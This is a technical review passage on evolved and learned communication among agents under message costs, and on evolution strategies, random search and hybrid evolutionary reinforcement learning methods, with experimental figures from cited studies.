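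Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, found a similar trap. Their sender knew which of five sites held food and could tell a receiver by varying the strength of a signal. But the sender also returned to the nest sooner when the food was nearby, which incidentally revealed the site, and all 40 populations came to rely on this timing instead. The receivers spent 47% of their time at the right site, compared with 20% without communication. When the experimenters fixed the sender's movements so that timing carried no information, the populations used signal strength and reached 51%, but they took 42 times as many generations to do better than without communication.

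An evolved code also stays fixed once the robots are at work. Cambier and colleagues would prefer robots to negotiate words as they go, using the language games that Luc Steels began to develop in the 1990s. In the simplest game, a speaker broadcasts a word for an object. If the hearer knows the word, it drops its other words for that object. Otherwise, it adds the word to its list. Swarms can agree on a single word this way without evolution or gradients.

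Messages can also evolve in a search over programs. In *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots endowed with local communication*, Hasselmann and Birattari (2020) let small robots broadcast one bit with no predefined meaning and searched over finite-state machines with up to four states. The search determined when robots sent the bit and how they responded to receiving it, and it typically produced a useful meaning for the bit.

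### Silent agents in a signalling population

Witkowski and Ikegami (2016), in *Emergence of Swarming Behavior*, deducted energy from agents for signalling. About 200 simulated agents flew around inside a cube, searching for a food source they could not sense, and could hear only each other. Each step of movement used 0.01 units of energy, and a signal used up to 0.001, in proportion to its strength. An agent that collected enough energy produced a slightly mutated copy of itself, and one that ran out died.

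After roughly 100,000 steps the agents began to move in clusters, which helped them stay near the food once some of them had found it. Their average distance from it eventually fell to as little as 50 units, compared with about 400 in runs without signals. The agents kept signalling despite the penalty, and signals mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 of full strength.

The experimenters then picked five agents at random and changed only the weights that controlled their signals, so that they fell silent but still responded to others. The descendants of these five replaced the whole population within about 200,000 steps, and the clustering disappeared. At a signal strength of 0.35, silence reduced an agent's energy use by only about 3%, but the silent agents benefited from the clusters as much as the agents that spent energy on signalling. When the simulation continued, signalling eventually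 evolved again.

Such a takeover did not happen in the ordinary runs, where each mutation changed a weight by at most 0.05. Signals weakened over time but did not vanish. Witkowski and Ikegami think that groups whose signals became too weak lost out to other groups before silence could spread. The system's stability then depends on the size of the mutations, so this protection is fragile. Scoring the whole team, as Floreano and colleagues did in half of their experiments, removes the advantage an agent gains by staying silent.

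### A penalty on vocabulary

A designer may also want agents to use few different signals, so that a person can learn the code or a message needs fewer bits. Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Context-Dependent Communication Under Environmental Constraints*, trained a sender and a receiver together with an evolution strategy that used paired perturbations. There were nine objects, which we can think of as three shapes in three colours. In each episode the receiver had to pick a target out of three random objects after getting one signal from the sender. Fitness was

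accuracy − c · vocabulary,

where c was 0, 0.05 or 0.1.

Without the penalty, all pairs reached top accuracy and each signal stood for a single object. With it, the vocabulary measure fell from slightly above 4 to between 1.4 and 2.6, and most pairs used ambiguous signals. One signal might stand for both a red circle and a yellow square, which causes no confusion unless both are among the three objects. Accuracy stayed above 88%, although someone who heard the signals without seeing the three objects could have identified the target at most 78% of the time. Senders that could see all three objects reused signals more than senders that saw only the target. At the higher penalty, four signals made up over 99% of their messages in nine of ten runs.

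Główka and colleagues measured the entropy of each on/off symbol in a signal and averaged over the symbols, rather than counting the signals in use. A symbol's entropy is 1 if it is on in half of all messages, 0.47 if it is on in a tenth, and 0 if it never changes. Their reported values must use another scale, since such an average cannot exceed 1. They chose this continuous measure because it is convenient for gradient optimisation. It varies smoothly with the sender's probabilities, so backpropagation could have handled the penalty as well, and the study doesn't show that an evolution strategy was necessary. A plain count of the signals in use would have been a stronger test.

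### Learning when to send

Gradient-based methods usually give each agent a gate, a small network that determines at each step whether the agent sends a message. The policy gradient can train this gate, as the first section showed.

*Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) uses a gate that compares an agent's current message with the last one it sent. Agents that receive nothing new continue to use the old message. In the first stage of training, the agents learn to act and to encode messages while everyone sends at every step. In the second, Hu and colleagues freeze those networks and train only the gate, with a penalty for each message. This avoids the problem of signals without responses, because the agents have already learned to respond to messages before the penalty is introduced.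 All the agents share the same networks, like Floreano's identical robots.

In one task, two agents had to reach moving destinations that only the other agent could see. When allowed to send messages in up to half of all steps, they did so in 46% and finished in 16.5 steps on average, compared with 16.2 under full communication. Three other methods needed between 34 and 39 steps at the same limit. Under tighter limits, the agents sent messages in only 14% of steps and still performed almost as well. The advantage was smaller in a task where a team of predators chased prey. There, a method that lets only the most useful senders transmit did about equally well. Memory of old messages was essential, because when Hu and colleagues replaced missing messages with zeros, the agents drifted towards sending all the time.

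Shibata, Jimbo and Matsubara (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning of event-triggered communication and control for multi-agent cooperative transport*, trained simulated robots to push a load together. In each episode, one robot broke down after five seconds, and the others were not told. A robot requested data whenever a particular output of its network was above zero, and was penalized a fixed amount for doing so. The training method used a critic, so it could learn the effect of this threshold without differentiating it.

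| Communication | Success rate | Data items received |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, every 0.25 seconds | 99% | 8,100 |
| Everything, every 5 seconds | 87% | 410 |
| None | 84% | 0 |
| Learned requests | 99% | 130 |

Just after one robot broke down, a neighbour requested its speed command and then changed its own pushing position. In a simpler task, where an earlier analysis had shown that no communication was needed, the robots learned to request almost nothing. Shibata and colleagues found the communication penalty for each task by trial and error, and one penalty was 20 times the other.

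### A message budget with a changing price

An engineer often knows how many messages a channel can carry but not what price would keep agents within that limit. Hu and colleagues therefore adjusted the price during training. The agents maximise

return − λ · (messages sent − budget),

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as the price per message. After each round of training, λ changes to

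max(0, λ + η · (messages sent − budget)),

where η is a step size. Suppose the budget is 20 messages, the agents sent 30, η is 0.05 and λ is 1. The new price is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. A message that raises the return by 1.2 was worth sending at the old price but isn't at the new one. If the agents then send only 18 messages, the price falls to 1.4. Ideally it settles where they use exactly their budget, or at zero if they don't need all of it.

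The update for λ uses only a count of messages, so it would work equally well in an evolutionary search that subtracts λ per message from fitness. The search could also discard any candidate that exceeds the budget, as Howard and colleagues did with walking machines that were too slow.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, compared a changing multiplier with a fixed penalty of 0.01 times the square of the excess over the message budget. Agents exceeded the budget by 8% on average with the fixed penalty and by less than 2% with the multiplier, but the multiplier needed more careful tuning. Squaring the excess probably explains much of the difference, because it makes the penalty for a small excess very small. With a budget of 20, the penalty is 1 for sending 30 messages but only 0.01 for sending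 21.

Both methods limit only the average number of messages per episode. A team that sends 10 messages in half of its episodes and 30 in the others meets a budget of 20, but it will jam a channel that can carry only 25 per episode. A limit on every episode is a cost on the whole run, like peak power, and the agents would need to know how much of the budget they have already used.

### Constrained communication in 2026

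Farooq and Iqbal also made the messages themselves discrete. Each one is the number of an entry in a learned list of 16, which takes four bits. They train the gate by replacing its yes-or-no choice with a number between 0 and 1 that gradually becomes sharper, and they use the straight-through estimator for the choice of entry. Their comparison included these methods:

| Method | Success rate | Bits per episode |
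|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.8% | 0 |
| Random gate | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Scheduled senders | 26.5% | 850 |
| Full communication | 35.2% | 2,800 |
| Learned gate and discrete messages | 38.8% | 800 |

Without a penalty on messages, the last method sent 2,891 bits and succeeded only 35.2% of the time, so the penalty did not hurt the team here and may have helped it. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025) also trained discrete messages with gradients. In one task, its best agents earned rewards near −2, while agents trained by other methods sent 100 to 10,000 times as much data and mostly earned between −10 and −20.

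A learned gate blocks few messages if sending them isn't penalized. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, tested an older method with such a gate on cooperative tasks and found that the gate in effect stayed open. They instead limited message size in advance, using a budget equal to the product of the share of the team that receives a message, the number of rounds per step and the count of numbers in each message. Eight numbers sent to half of the team therefore count the same as four sent to everyone. In many earlier designs, an agent used the same internal summary for its messages and its own decisions, so shorter messages also made it worse at acting. Canesse and colleagues separated the two, and their agents lost less performance as the budget shrank.

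Other work from 2026 restricts communication in different ways. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, 2026), agents exchange messages only with neighbours, who can pass information on, but there is no penalty per message. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) studies how to order a message's content so that it is still useful if the end is cut off. *Receiver-Specific Interventional Valuation of Semantic Atoms for Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) considers what to send to each receiver when every link has its own budget. In *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (2026), agents send fewer messages during learning by communicating only when a measured change passes a threshold or too many rounds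 have gone by. This is closer to the traffic between training computers than to the messages a trained team sends.

### Which approach handles message costs better

On the published evidence, gradient-based methods handle message costs better than evolutionary methods. They have kept teams close to a stated budget and, in several tasks, matched the performance of full communication with a small fraction of the messages. The evolutionary experiments mostly tested whether signals would appear and who would benefit from them, and none required agents to meet a message budget.

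There seems to be no side-by-side comparison of direct search and gradient training. Hu and colleagues, Farooq and Iqbal, and Canesse and colleagues tested their methods only against others trained with gradients. Hasselmann and Birattari compared two ways of finding messages, both forms of direct search. A fair test would give both approaches the same networks, budget and number of episodes.

Gradient methods would probably do better in such a test if the cost is a sum over messages, since they can assign each message's cost to the step that caused it. When messages are continuous, backpropagation can also run from the receiver's action back into the sender's network and show how the message should change. Direct search would have a better chance if the cost came from a limit on peak traffic or a count of distinct signals, because either method would then get only one score per run. It would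 also have a better chance if programs controlled the agents.

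## 2013 to 2019: deep reinforcement learning and the return of evolution strategies

In 2013, a team at the AI company DeepMind combined a deep neural network with Q-learning, the value-based method that had failed to balance two poles without speed inputs. Their deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. Its input was the last four frames, which together showed how objects were moving. Policy gradient methods for deep networks followed. A3C runs many copies of an agent in parallel and combines their gradients. TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, limits how much each update can change the policy.

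Evolution looked obsolete next to these methods. A network for Atari has about 1.7 million weights, so the covariance matrix of CMA-ES would need 1.4 trillion entries. Salimans and colleagues recall a common belief that evolution strategies could not work with so many weights. Their experiments at OpenAI challenged that belief in March 2017.

### OpenAI's evolution strategy

The method, often called OpenAI ES, uses the same gradient estimate as Sehnke's group in 2010. Each round adds Gaussian noise to the current weights θ, runs every perturbed copy for one episode, and moves θ by

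α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ,

where Fᵢ is the return of copy i, εᵢ is its noise, n is the number of copies and α is a step size. The noise size σ is fixed and the same for every weight, so the search has no covariance matrix to learn.

Like Sehnke's group, Salimans and colleagues ran the copies in pairs with opposite noise, called mirrored pairs. They also replaced each return with its rank so that, as in CMA-ES, one lucky episode couldn't dominate the update.

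Ranking returns can hide costs that are rare but large. Suppose one gait scores 10 in nine episodes out of ten but −200 in the tenth because the robot falls, while a careful gait always scores 5. The first gait averages −11, yet it ranks higher 90% of the time, so ranking favours it. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) objects more generally that ranks change the direction of the updates and make it hard to tell what the method is optimising.

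Weight noise is useful only if it changes what the agent does. In some Atari games, most perturbed networks always chose one action, whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues solved this with virtual batch normalisation. Ordinary batch normalisation rescales each signal inside a network by subtracting its average over a batch of observations and dividing by its spread. A signal that varies only between 4.9 and 5.1 then varies between about −1 and 1, so small differences between images have more influence on the action. The virtual version takes the average and spread from a fixed batch chosen at the start of training.

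"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" (2017) divided the range of each continuous action into ten steps for two robot tasks, hopping and swimming. The actions then jumped from one value to the next, which made the robots try more varied behaviour.

### One number per episode

In parallel training with policy gradients, each worker usually has to send a whole gradient. For 1.7 million weights at four bytes each, that is 6.8 megabytes per update. A worker in OpenAI ES needs to send only the return of its episode, which fits in four bytes.

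Shared random seeds make this possible. A seed is the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random numbers, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Each worker knows the others' seeds, so it can recreate their noise, combine it with the returns they report and calculate the same update. To save time, workers create a large block of random numbers at the start and take the noise for each episode from a random position in the block.

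The code that OpenAI released sends more data than this. According to *Importance Weighted Evolution Strategies* (Campos, Giro-i-Nieto and Torres, 2018), a master process sends the full set of weights to the workers at the start of each round. The workers reply with their returns, so they still send very little data to the master.

Workers can also lose time waiting for the longest episode to end. Salimans and colleagues reduced this wait by capping episode length. A cap at twice the average length, for example, keeps the processors busy more than half the time. *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes another option, in which a central process updates the weights as soon as enough returns have arrived.

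Adjodah, Calacci and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Communication Topologies Between Learning Agents in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether every worker should share results with every other. They gave each worker its own weights and let it learn only from its neighbours in a random network, except in occasional rounds when all workers copied the best one. On one humanoid task, 1,000 workers connected in this way did as well as 3,000 that all shared their results. On another, 1,000 sparsely connected workers scored 6,847, compared with 762 for 1,000 fully connected workers. But Salimans and colleagues had reached 6,000 on that task with full sharing, so a weak baseline may explain part of the gain.

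### Results on robots and Atari games

The hardest robot task was making a simulated humanoid walk. Salimans and colleagues solved it in 10 minutes with 1,440 processor cores on 80 machines. A single machine with 18 cores took about 11 hours, so 80 times as many cores made the search roughly 66 times faster. A3C typically took about 10 hours on 32 cores.

On Atari, ES trained for an hour on 720 cores and A3C for a day on 32. ES scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. It used 1 billion frames per game, compared with 320 million for A3C, and Salimans and colleagues estimate that ES needs 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C on most games. The two methods used about the same amount of computation, because ES doesn't need backpropagation or a critic.

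The amount of data ES needed relative to TRPO varied widely across simulated robots. To match TRPO's final performance, ES took 0.3 times as many time steps for a swimming robot and 0.6 times as many for the two-legged runner HalfCheetah, but 7 times as many for the one-legged Hopper and 8 times as many for the two-legged Walker2d.

ES also explored differently. Some humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO. These gaits earned 70% to 100% of the best return. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, however, a random network is very unlikely to reach the first key, which an agent taking random actions occasionally does.

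ES is a poor choice when backpropagation can compute the exact gradient. In a preliminary test on recognising handwritten digits, it was up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. ES competes with policy gradients because they also have to estimate their gradient from trial runs.

### Variance and episode length

Salimans and colleagues explain when ES should have the advantage by comparing the noise in the two estimates. Both methods multiply the return by the slope of a log-probability. For a policy gradient, this slope is a sum over all the actions in the episode,

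Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ).

If the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps T. ES draws noise only once per episode, so the variance of its slope, ε/σ, doesn't depend on T.

Suppose a policy has one weight, and its action at each step is a torque equal to that weight plus standard normal noise. Over an episode of T steps, the slope of the actions' log-probability with respect to the weight is the sum of T noise values, which has variance T. If the return varies equally in 10-step and 1,000-step episodes and depends only weakly on any one action, an agent needs about 100 times as many of the 1,000-step episodes to estimate the policy gradient equally precisely.

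Policy gradient methods reduce this noise by discounting later rewards and using a critic. Both can bias the estimate when actions have long-lasting effects. To test how much these techniques matter, Salimans and colleagues ran TRPO without discounting or its neural critic. TRPO then needed 4.3 times as many steps to match its normal performance on Hopper and 7.8 times as many on Walker2d, compared with 6.9 and 7.9 times as many for ES. Much of TRPO's advantage in data efficiency therefore seems to come from reducing variance, and less from putting the noise in the actions.

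The same argument explains why ES is insensitive to how often the agent acts. Atari agents usually repeat each action for several frames, and repeating it for fewer frames gives each episode more steps. In Pong, ES learned at about the same speed whether the agent repeated each action for one, two, three or four frames.

### The number of weights

More weights make the ES estimate noisier. Suppose that, near the current weights, fitness is a sloping plane with gradient g over d weights. Averaged over n mirrored pairs, the estimate has a useful part of length about |g| and a random part at right angles to it of length about

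|g| · √(d/n).

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) repeated the humanoid experiment with OpenAI's settings. Their network had about 167,000 weights, and each update used 10,000 episodes, or 5,000 pairs. With these numbers, the random part of each update is almost six times as long as the useful part, so the update points about 80 degrees away from the true gradient. The two parts would be equally long with 167,000 pairs, and a network with twice as many weights would need twice as many pairs.

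Salimans and colleagues reply that the difficulty of the search depends on the problem's effective dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of weights. Suppose a linear model predicts a number, and we give it two copies of every input. It now has twice as many weights, but the problem is no harder, because only the sum of each pair of weights affects the prediction. With half the learning rate and half the noise variance, the search would behave exactly as before. (Salimans and colleagues halve the standard deviation, but the variances of the two noise values add, so the standard deviation should be divided by √2.) In such a model, much of the random part of an update has no effect on fitness.

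On Atari, larger networks even did slightly better than smaller ones. This fits the argument, though Salimans and colleagues didn't measure the effective dimension of any of their tasks. A later section covers theoretical work from 2025 on the same question for much larger networks.

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, put episode length and the number of weights into one analysis. They calculated how many episodes each kind of search needs at most to bring the squared length of the gradient below a tolerance t. In a noisy environment, leaving out constants, the bounds are

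weight noise: d²/t³, and action noise: p²H⁴/t⁴,

where d is the number of weights, p the number of values in an action and H the length of the episode. Doubling the number of weights quadruples the first bound and leaves the second unchanged. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies the second by 16 and leaves the first unchanged.

Their experiments fit this pattern. In a task with one-step episodes, a network with 21,840 weights classified handwritten digits, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A policy gradient learned faster than random search over the weights. Vemula and colleagues also trained linear policies with only 16 weights for Swimmer and 102 for HalfCheetah. Adding noise to the actions worked better for short episodes, but adding noise to the weights worked clearly better as episodes grew towards 200 steps.

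These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that either method needs that many episodes. The action-noise method in the analysis changes a single action per episode and has no critic, which makes it much weaker than TRPO. Both bounds also assume that the expected return varies smoothly with the weights, so they are of little use for policies or costs that change discontinuously.

### A genetic algorithm with four million weights

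OpenAI ES follows an estimated gradient. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a search could work without one. Its genetic algorithm for Atari kept the 20 best of 1,000 networks in each generation as parents. It made each new network by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding a little Gaussian noise to all of its more than four million weights. It used no crossover, and the best network passed unchanged into the next generation.

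They stored each network as a list of random seeds, one for its initial weights and one for each mutation. Each list took a few thousand bytes, 8,000 to 50,000 times less than storing the weights. The method works only for networks evolved this way.

Such and colleagues compared five methods on 13 games. The table gives the scores for six of them.

| Game | DQN | A3C | ES | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
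|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 1,164 | 4,536 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −7,679 | −6,502 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 488 | 969 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 26,371 | 76,273 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,197 | 1,850 |
| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 36 | 60 |

Of the 13 games, A3C scored best on four, and DQN, ES and the genetic algorithm each scored best on three. DQN used only 200 million frames, while the others used 1 billion. The A3C scores come from a four-day run. Its tests started at positions taken from human play, while the other agents started normally.

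Random search generated networks without selection between rounds and kept the best one. It beat DQN on three games, ES on three and A3C on six. On Frostbite, it found a network that builds an igloo by jumping across moving ice floes and then enters it. The network's median score in 200 new tests was 3,170, about four times DQN's. Some of these games are evidently easier than the learning methods' scores suggested, so beating DQN on them is weak evidence that a method can learn complex behaviour. The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, and the difference was significant on nine.

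The genetic algorithm was much less efficient than ES on the humanoid. It needed about 1,500 generations of 62,505 episodes each, or roughly 94 million episodes, to reach a score of 6,000, while ES needed about 1 million. Such and colleagues could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that ES combines thousands of perturbations in each update, while this genetic algorithm never combines mutations from different networks. Policy gradients can also handle the reward on this task, which includes penalties for energy use and hard impacts at every step.

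Such and colleagues also built a maze in which moving straight towards the goal leads to a dead end. DQN, a policy gradient method, ES and the ordinary genetic algorithm all failed. The genetic algorithm succeeded with novelty search, which ignores the reward and selects networks that finish in places where few others have been.

### Simpler evolution strategies

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether OpenAI's additions to the basic evolution strategy were necessary. They used a design from the 1970s, which moves the weights to a weighted average of the 50 best of 798 perturbed copies. They kept virtual batch normalisation and the shared block of noise, but left out mirrored pairs and the more advanced rule for the size of each update. They also removed the automatic adjustment of σ, because it hardly changed σ with 1.7 million weights and at most a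 few thousand updates.

They trained both methods three times on each of eight Atari games. After five hours, the simpler strategy was significantly better in 9 of the 24 comparisons and worse in 7. OpenAI's particular update rule was therefore not essential on these games.

Both strategies often got stuck. In Seaquest, the submarine dived to the bottom and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. In Qbert, the simpler strategy found a previously unknown bug that made the platforms blink and the score rise sharply. One of its three runs on this game averaged 263,242 points, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137. When the score is the only training signal, both evolutionary search and policy gradients favor high scores, whether they come from a bug or from good play.

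### Linear policies and the spread across seeds

Mania and colleagues simplified the policy as well. Their augmented random search (ARS) trains a linear policy, a single matrix of weights that maps observations directly to actions. It tests mirrored pairs of perturbations and changes the basic search in three ways: it divides each update by the standard deviation of the returns, rescales the inputs to similar ranges, and in some versions ignores pairs in which neither perturbation earned a high return.

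The first change matters because returns vary more as the robot improves. A small perturbation can make a fast-walking humanoid fall, which lowers its return by thousands of points. Without the division, updates after 300 rounds would have been about a thousand times as large as those at the start.

The next table gives the millions of time steps each method needed to reach a given return.

| Task | Return | ARS | ES | TRPO |
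|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 128 | 0.06 | 1.39 | 4.59 |
| Hopper | 3,403 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 4.56 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,386 | 0.59 | 2.88 | 5.00 |
| Walker2d | 3,830 | 8.14 | 37.9 | 4.81 |

ARS needed less data than ES on all four tasks and less than TRPO on three. It also trained the humanoid with up to 15 times less processor time than ES. The humanoid's linear policy reached a best average return of 11,600 with 6,392 weights, compared with about 167,000 weights in the network from OpenAI's code. These walking tasks therefore don't require a large network, so success on them is weak evidence that direct search can train one when a task needs it.

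Under the standard reward, the humanoid receives 5 points for every step it stays upright, so it can earn nearly 5,000 in a 1,000-step episode by standing still. ARS often settled on such policies, much as a search with a heavy energy penalty can settle on one that keeps the robot motionless. Mania and colleagues therefore trained without the bonus for staying upright and restored it for the final tests.

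The ARS figures in the table are averages over three random seeds, with settings tuned on those same seeds. The ES and TRPO figures come from Salimans and colleagues, who used six seeds. Mania and colleagues then tried 100 new seeds, and ARS learned successfully on about 70% of them for most tasks, but on only 20% for Walker2d. On a machine with 48 cores, the humanoid reached a return of 6,000 within 13 minutes on a quarter of the seeds and within 21 minutes on half, but a quarter took longer than 45 minutes. In some runs, the humanoid learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards.

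Mania and colleagues also point out that reported sample efficiency leaves out the runs used for tuning. If a researcher tries 50 settings and reports the fastest, the true total includes the samples used by the other 49. This applies to gradient methods too, many of which have more settings to tune than ARS.

### Weights that tolerate noise

Weights score higher on the smoothed objective when their neighbours also do well. Suppose fitness is 10 within 0.01 of one setting, 6 within 0.05 of another, and 0 everywhere else. With σ = 0.02, a perturbed copy of the first setting stays on its narrow peak 38% of the time, and a perturbed copy of the second stays on its wide peak 99% of the time. The smoothed scores are 3.8 and 5.9, so ES favours the wide peak even though it is lower. With σ = 0.004, the scores are 9.9 and 6.0, and ES favours the narrow peak.

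Lehman and colleagues found the same behaviour on simple two-dimensional landscapes. With large noise, ES crossed a gap of zero fitness if there was higher fitness beyond it, and otherwise stayed where it was. But it also stopped partway along a path that narrowed towards the best solution. In one landscape, it placed the average of its copies in a hole of zero fitness because most of the copies landed on the ring of high fitness around it. Deploying that average without noise would give the worst policy in the area.

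They then compared ten humanoid policies each from ES, the genetic algorithm and TRPO, all with returns of about 6,000. They perturbed each policy 1,000 times with the noise that ES had used in training, and divided the median return of the perturbed copies by the original return. ES policies kept a significantly larger share of their return than the others. TRPO policies were more robust than genetic algorithm policies, even when the genetic algorithm policies were perturbed only with the much smaller mutations used in their own training.

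A preference for robust weights can also stop the search. In the maze from *Deep Neuroevolution*, ES got stuck in front of a narrow corridor in eight of ten runs, apparently because too few of its perturbed copies could pass through. The genetic algorithm got further because it needs only one copy to succeed.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) seems to contradict Lehman and colleagues. It correctly shows that the ES estimate differs from one that first subtracts the fitness F(θ) of the unperturbed weights only by F(θ) times the average noise, which approaches zero as the number of copies grows. But both estimates use the same large perturbations, so both lead towards robust weights. How far the smoothed objective departs from the original depends on σ. *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement* (2025) notes that, for a smooth return,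 as σ falls, the error in the gradient shrinks with σ² while the variance of the estimate rises.

Robustness to changes in the weights could be useful on hardware that stores them imprecisely. Lehman and colleagues suggested that robust networks might need fewer bits per weight, but they didn't test this. Robustness to weight changes doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in the environment. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' best agent for Breakout averaged 106 points with a standard deviation of 158, and under some starting conditions it lost the game after scoring only a few points.

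### The best of many noisy scores

A search that keeps the best-scoring candidate tends to overestimate it, because the top score among many candidates usually reflects luck as well as a good policy. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true average score of 500, and single-episode scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 100. If each policy is scored on one episode, the highest score will be about 824, even though all the policies are equally good.

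If the true averages also differ, with a standard deviation of 50, the top score is about 862. Only a fifth of its lead over 500 reflects quality, because the true averages account for 50² of a total variance of 50² + 100². The winner's true average is therefore about 572, while the best policy in the population averages about 662. The selected policy is fairly good, but its score is about 290 points too high and it is probably not the best one.

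Such and colleagues reduced this overestimate by testing the ten best networks of each generation on 30 more episodes and keeping the one with the highest average. In the first example, with equal policies, this reduces the overestimate from 324 points to about 28. Some bias remains because they still chose the highest of ten averages, so for the final result they ran the chosen network on 200 further episodes. Costs can be underestimated in the same way, so a policy chosen because it used the least energy in one trial will probably use more in the next.

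OpenAI ES is less exposed to this error because it averages over thousands of copies and never has to select a single best one. Noise still makes its updates less accurate. *Direct Random Search for Fine Tuning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) used the same environment seed for both members of each mirrored pair, so both faced the same random events. If each score has a standard deviation of 100 and shared seeds give the two scores a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 141 to 45.

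### Sample efficiency after 2017

OpenAI compared ES with A3C and TRPO, which learn from fresh data and discard it after updating the policy. ES also discards its data after each update, and each update uses thousands of episodes. Methods based on Q-learning can reuse old data repeatedly, because a critic can learn from actions that an earlier policy chose.

Campos and colleagues tried to give ES a similar ability by reusing the episodes from each normal update for several more, weighting each perturbed copy by how likely the new search distribution would be to produce it. With a very small learning rate, up to four extra updates sped up learning on a four-legged robot, but a fifth made it worse. With the larger learning rates that suit ES better, the extra updates helped less or made training unstable, because the old copies were no longer typical of the new distribution.

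By early 2018, soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and rewards the policy for varying its actions, came close to ES's returns in far fewer steps. Mania and colleagues list SAC's return on Hopper as about 3,000 after 2 million steps, while ES had needed 31.6 million to reach 3,403. On Walker2d, SAC reached about 3,500 after 5 million steps, and ES took 37.9 million to reach 3,830. ARS did slightly better than SAC on both tasks, but on HalfCheetah it scored 5,024 after 10 million steps, compared with about 11,500 for SAC. The factor of 3 to 10 from 2017 compares ES with A3C and understates the gap between ES and gradient methods that reuse their data.

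Extra data is easy to generate in a fast simulator, but a physical robot has to collect every episode in real time. Parallel simulation has also reduced ES's advantage in training time, because PPO can learn from thousands of simulated robots at once, as in Rudin and colleagues' work on a four-legged robot.

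## 2017 to 2026: methods that combine evolution and gradients

Gradient methods with a critic can reuse their data, while evolutionary search handles delayed rewards and non-differentiable costs better. Since 2017, researchers have tried to combine these advantages. Some use evolution and gradients to improve the same policies. Others train the policy with gradients and use evolution to choose training settings, such as the learning rate or the reward. A third group uses gradients for most of the learning and evolves only a small controller.

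### One cycle of evolutionary reinforcement learning

Khadka and Tumer (2018), in *Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning*, paired a genetic algorithm with DDPG, a deterministic policy gradient method. Their system, ERL, has a population of ten policy networks and a separate learner, which consists of one more policy network and a critic. It also has a replay buffer that stores up to a million time steps. One cycle works as follows:

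1. Each of the ten networks runs for one or more episodes. Its average return is its fitness, and every time step goes into the replay buffer.
2. The genetic algorithm keeps the best one to three networks unchanged. It fills the other places by selection and crossover, and mutates most of the new networks, typically by adding 10% noise to about a tenth of their weights.
3. The separate learner runs one episode with noise in its actions, which also goes into the buffer.
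4. The critic trains on random batches of steps from the buffer, and the learner's policy follows the critic's gradient.
5. Every one to ten cycles, the learner's weights replace those of the weakest network in the population.

Selection spreads the copied policy if it is good and soon removes it if it is bad. The learner, in turn, gets varied data from policies that already score fairly well.

Khadka and Tumer tested ERL on balancing a double pendulum. With a reward at every step, DDPG and ERL both learned within 3,000 episodes, while the genetic algorithm alone needed about 22,000. They then withheld the whole reward until the end of each episode, which can last 1,000 steps. The genetic algorithm performed the same as before, DDPG failed completely, and ERL solved the task within 10,000 episodes. A cost such as peak power also becomes known only at the end of an episode, so this result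 is the clearest evidence that a hybrid can help with such costs.

On six simulated robot tasks with ordinary rewards, ERL beat DDPG on all of them, beat the genetic algorithm on five, and learned faster than PPO on four. In the other two, Hopper and Walker2d, the reward includes a bonus for staying upright, and the genetic algorithm run by itself settled on standing still. ERL also got stuck standing still at first, but its learner eventually found a better policy.

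How much evolution and DDPG each contributed depended on the task. The DDPG learner copied into the population ranked among the best networks 84% of the time on HalfCheetah, but selection discarded it 76% of the time on Swimmer. Performance fell by about 80% on both tasks without selection, but the mutated networks then filled the replay buffer with poor episodes. The test therefore shows that selection is necessary when a population is used, but it doesn't measure how much evolution adds to DDPG.

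### Gradient steps for half of the population

ERL only occasionally copies a single gradient-trained policy into its population. *CEM-RL* (Pourchot and Sigaud, 2018) applies gradient steps to half of the population in every generation. It evolves policies with the cross-entropy method (CEM), a relative of CMA-ES that here keeps a separate variance for each weight. Each generation, CEM samples ten policies from a Gaussian distribution. Five are evaluated unchanged, and the other five are first trained using the gradient of a shared critic. The best five of the ten then set the mean and variances for the next generation. If the gradient makes a policy worse, it is usually not selected, but its episode stays in the replay buffer.

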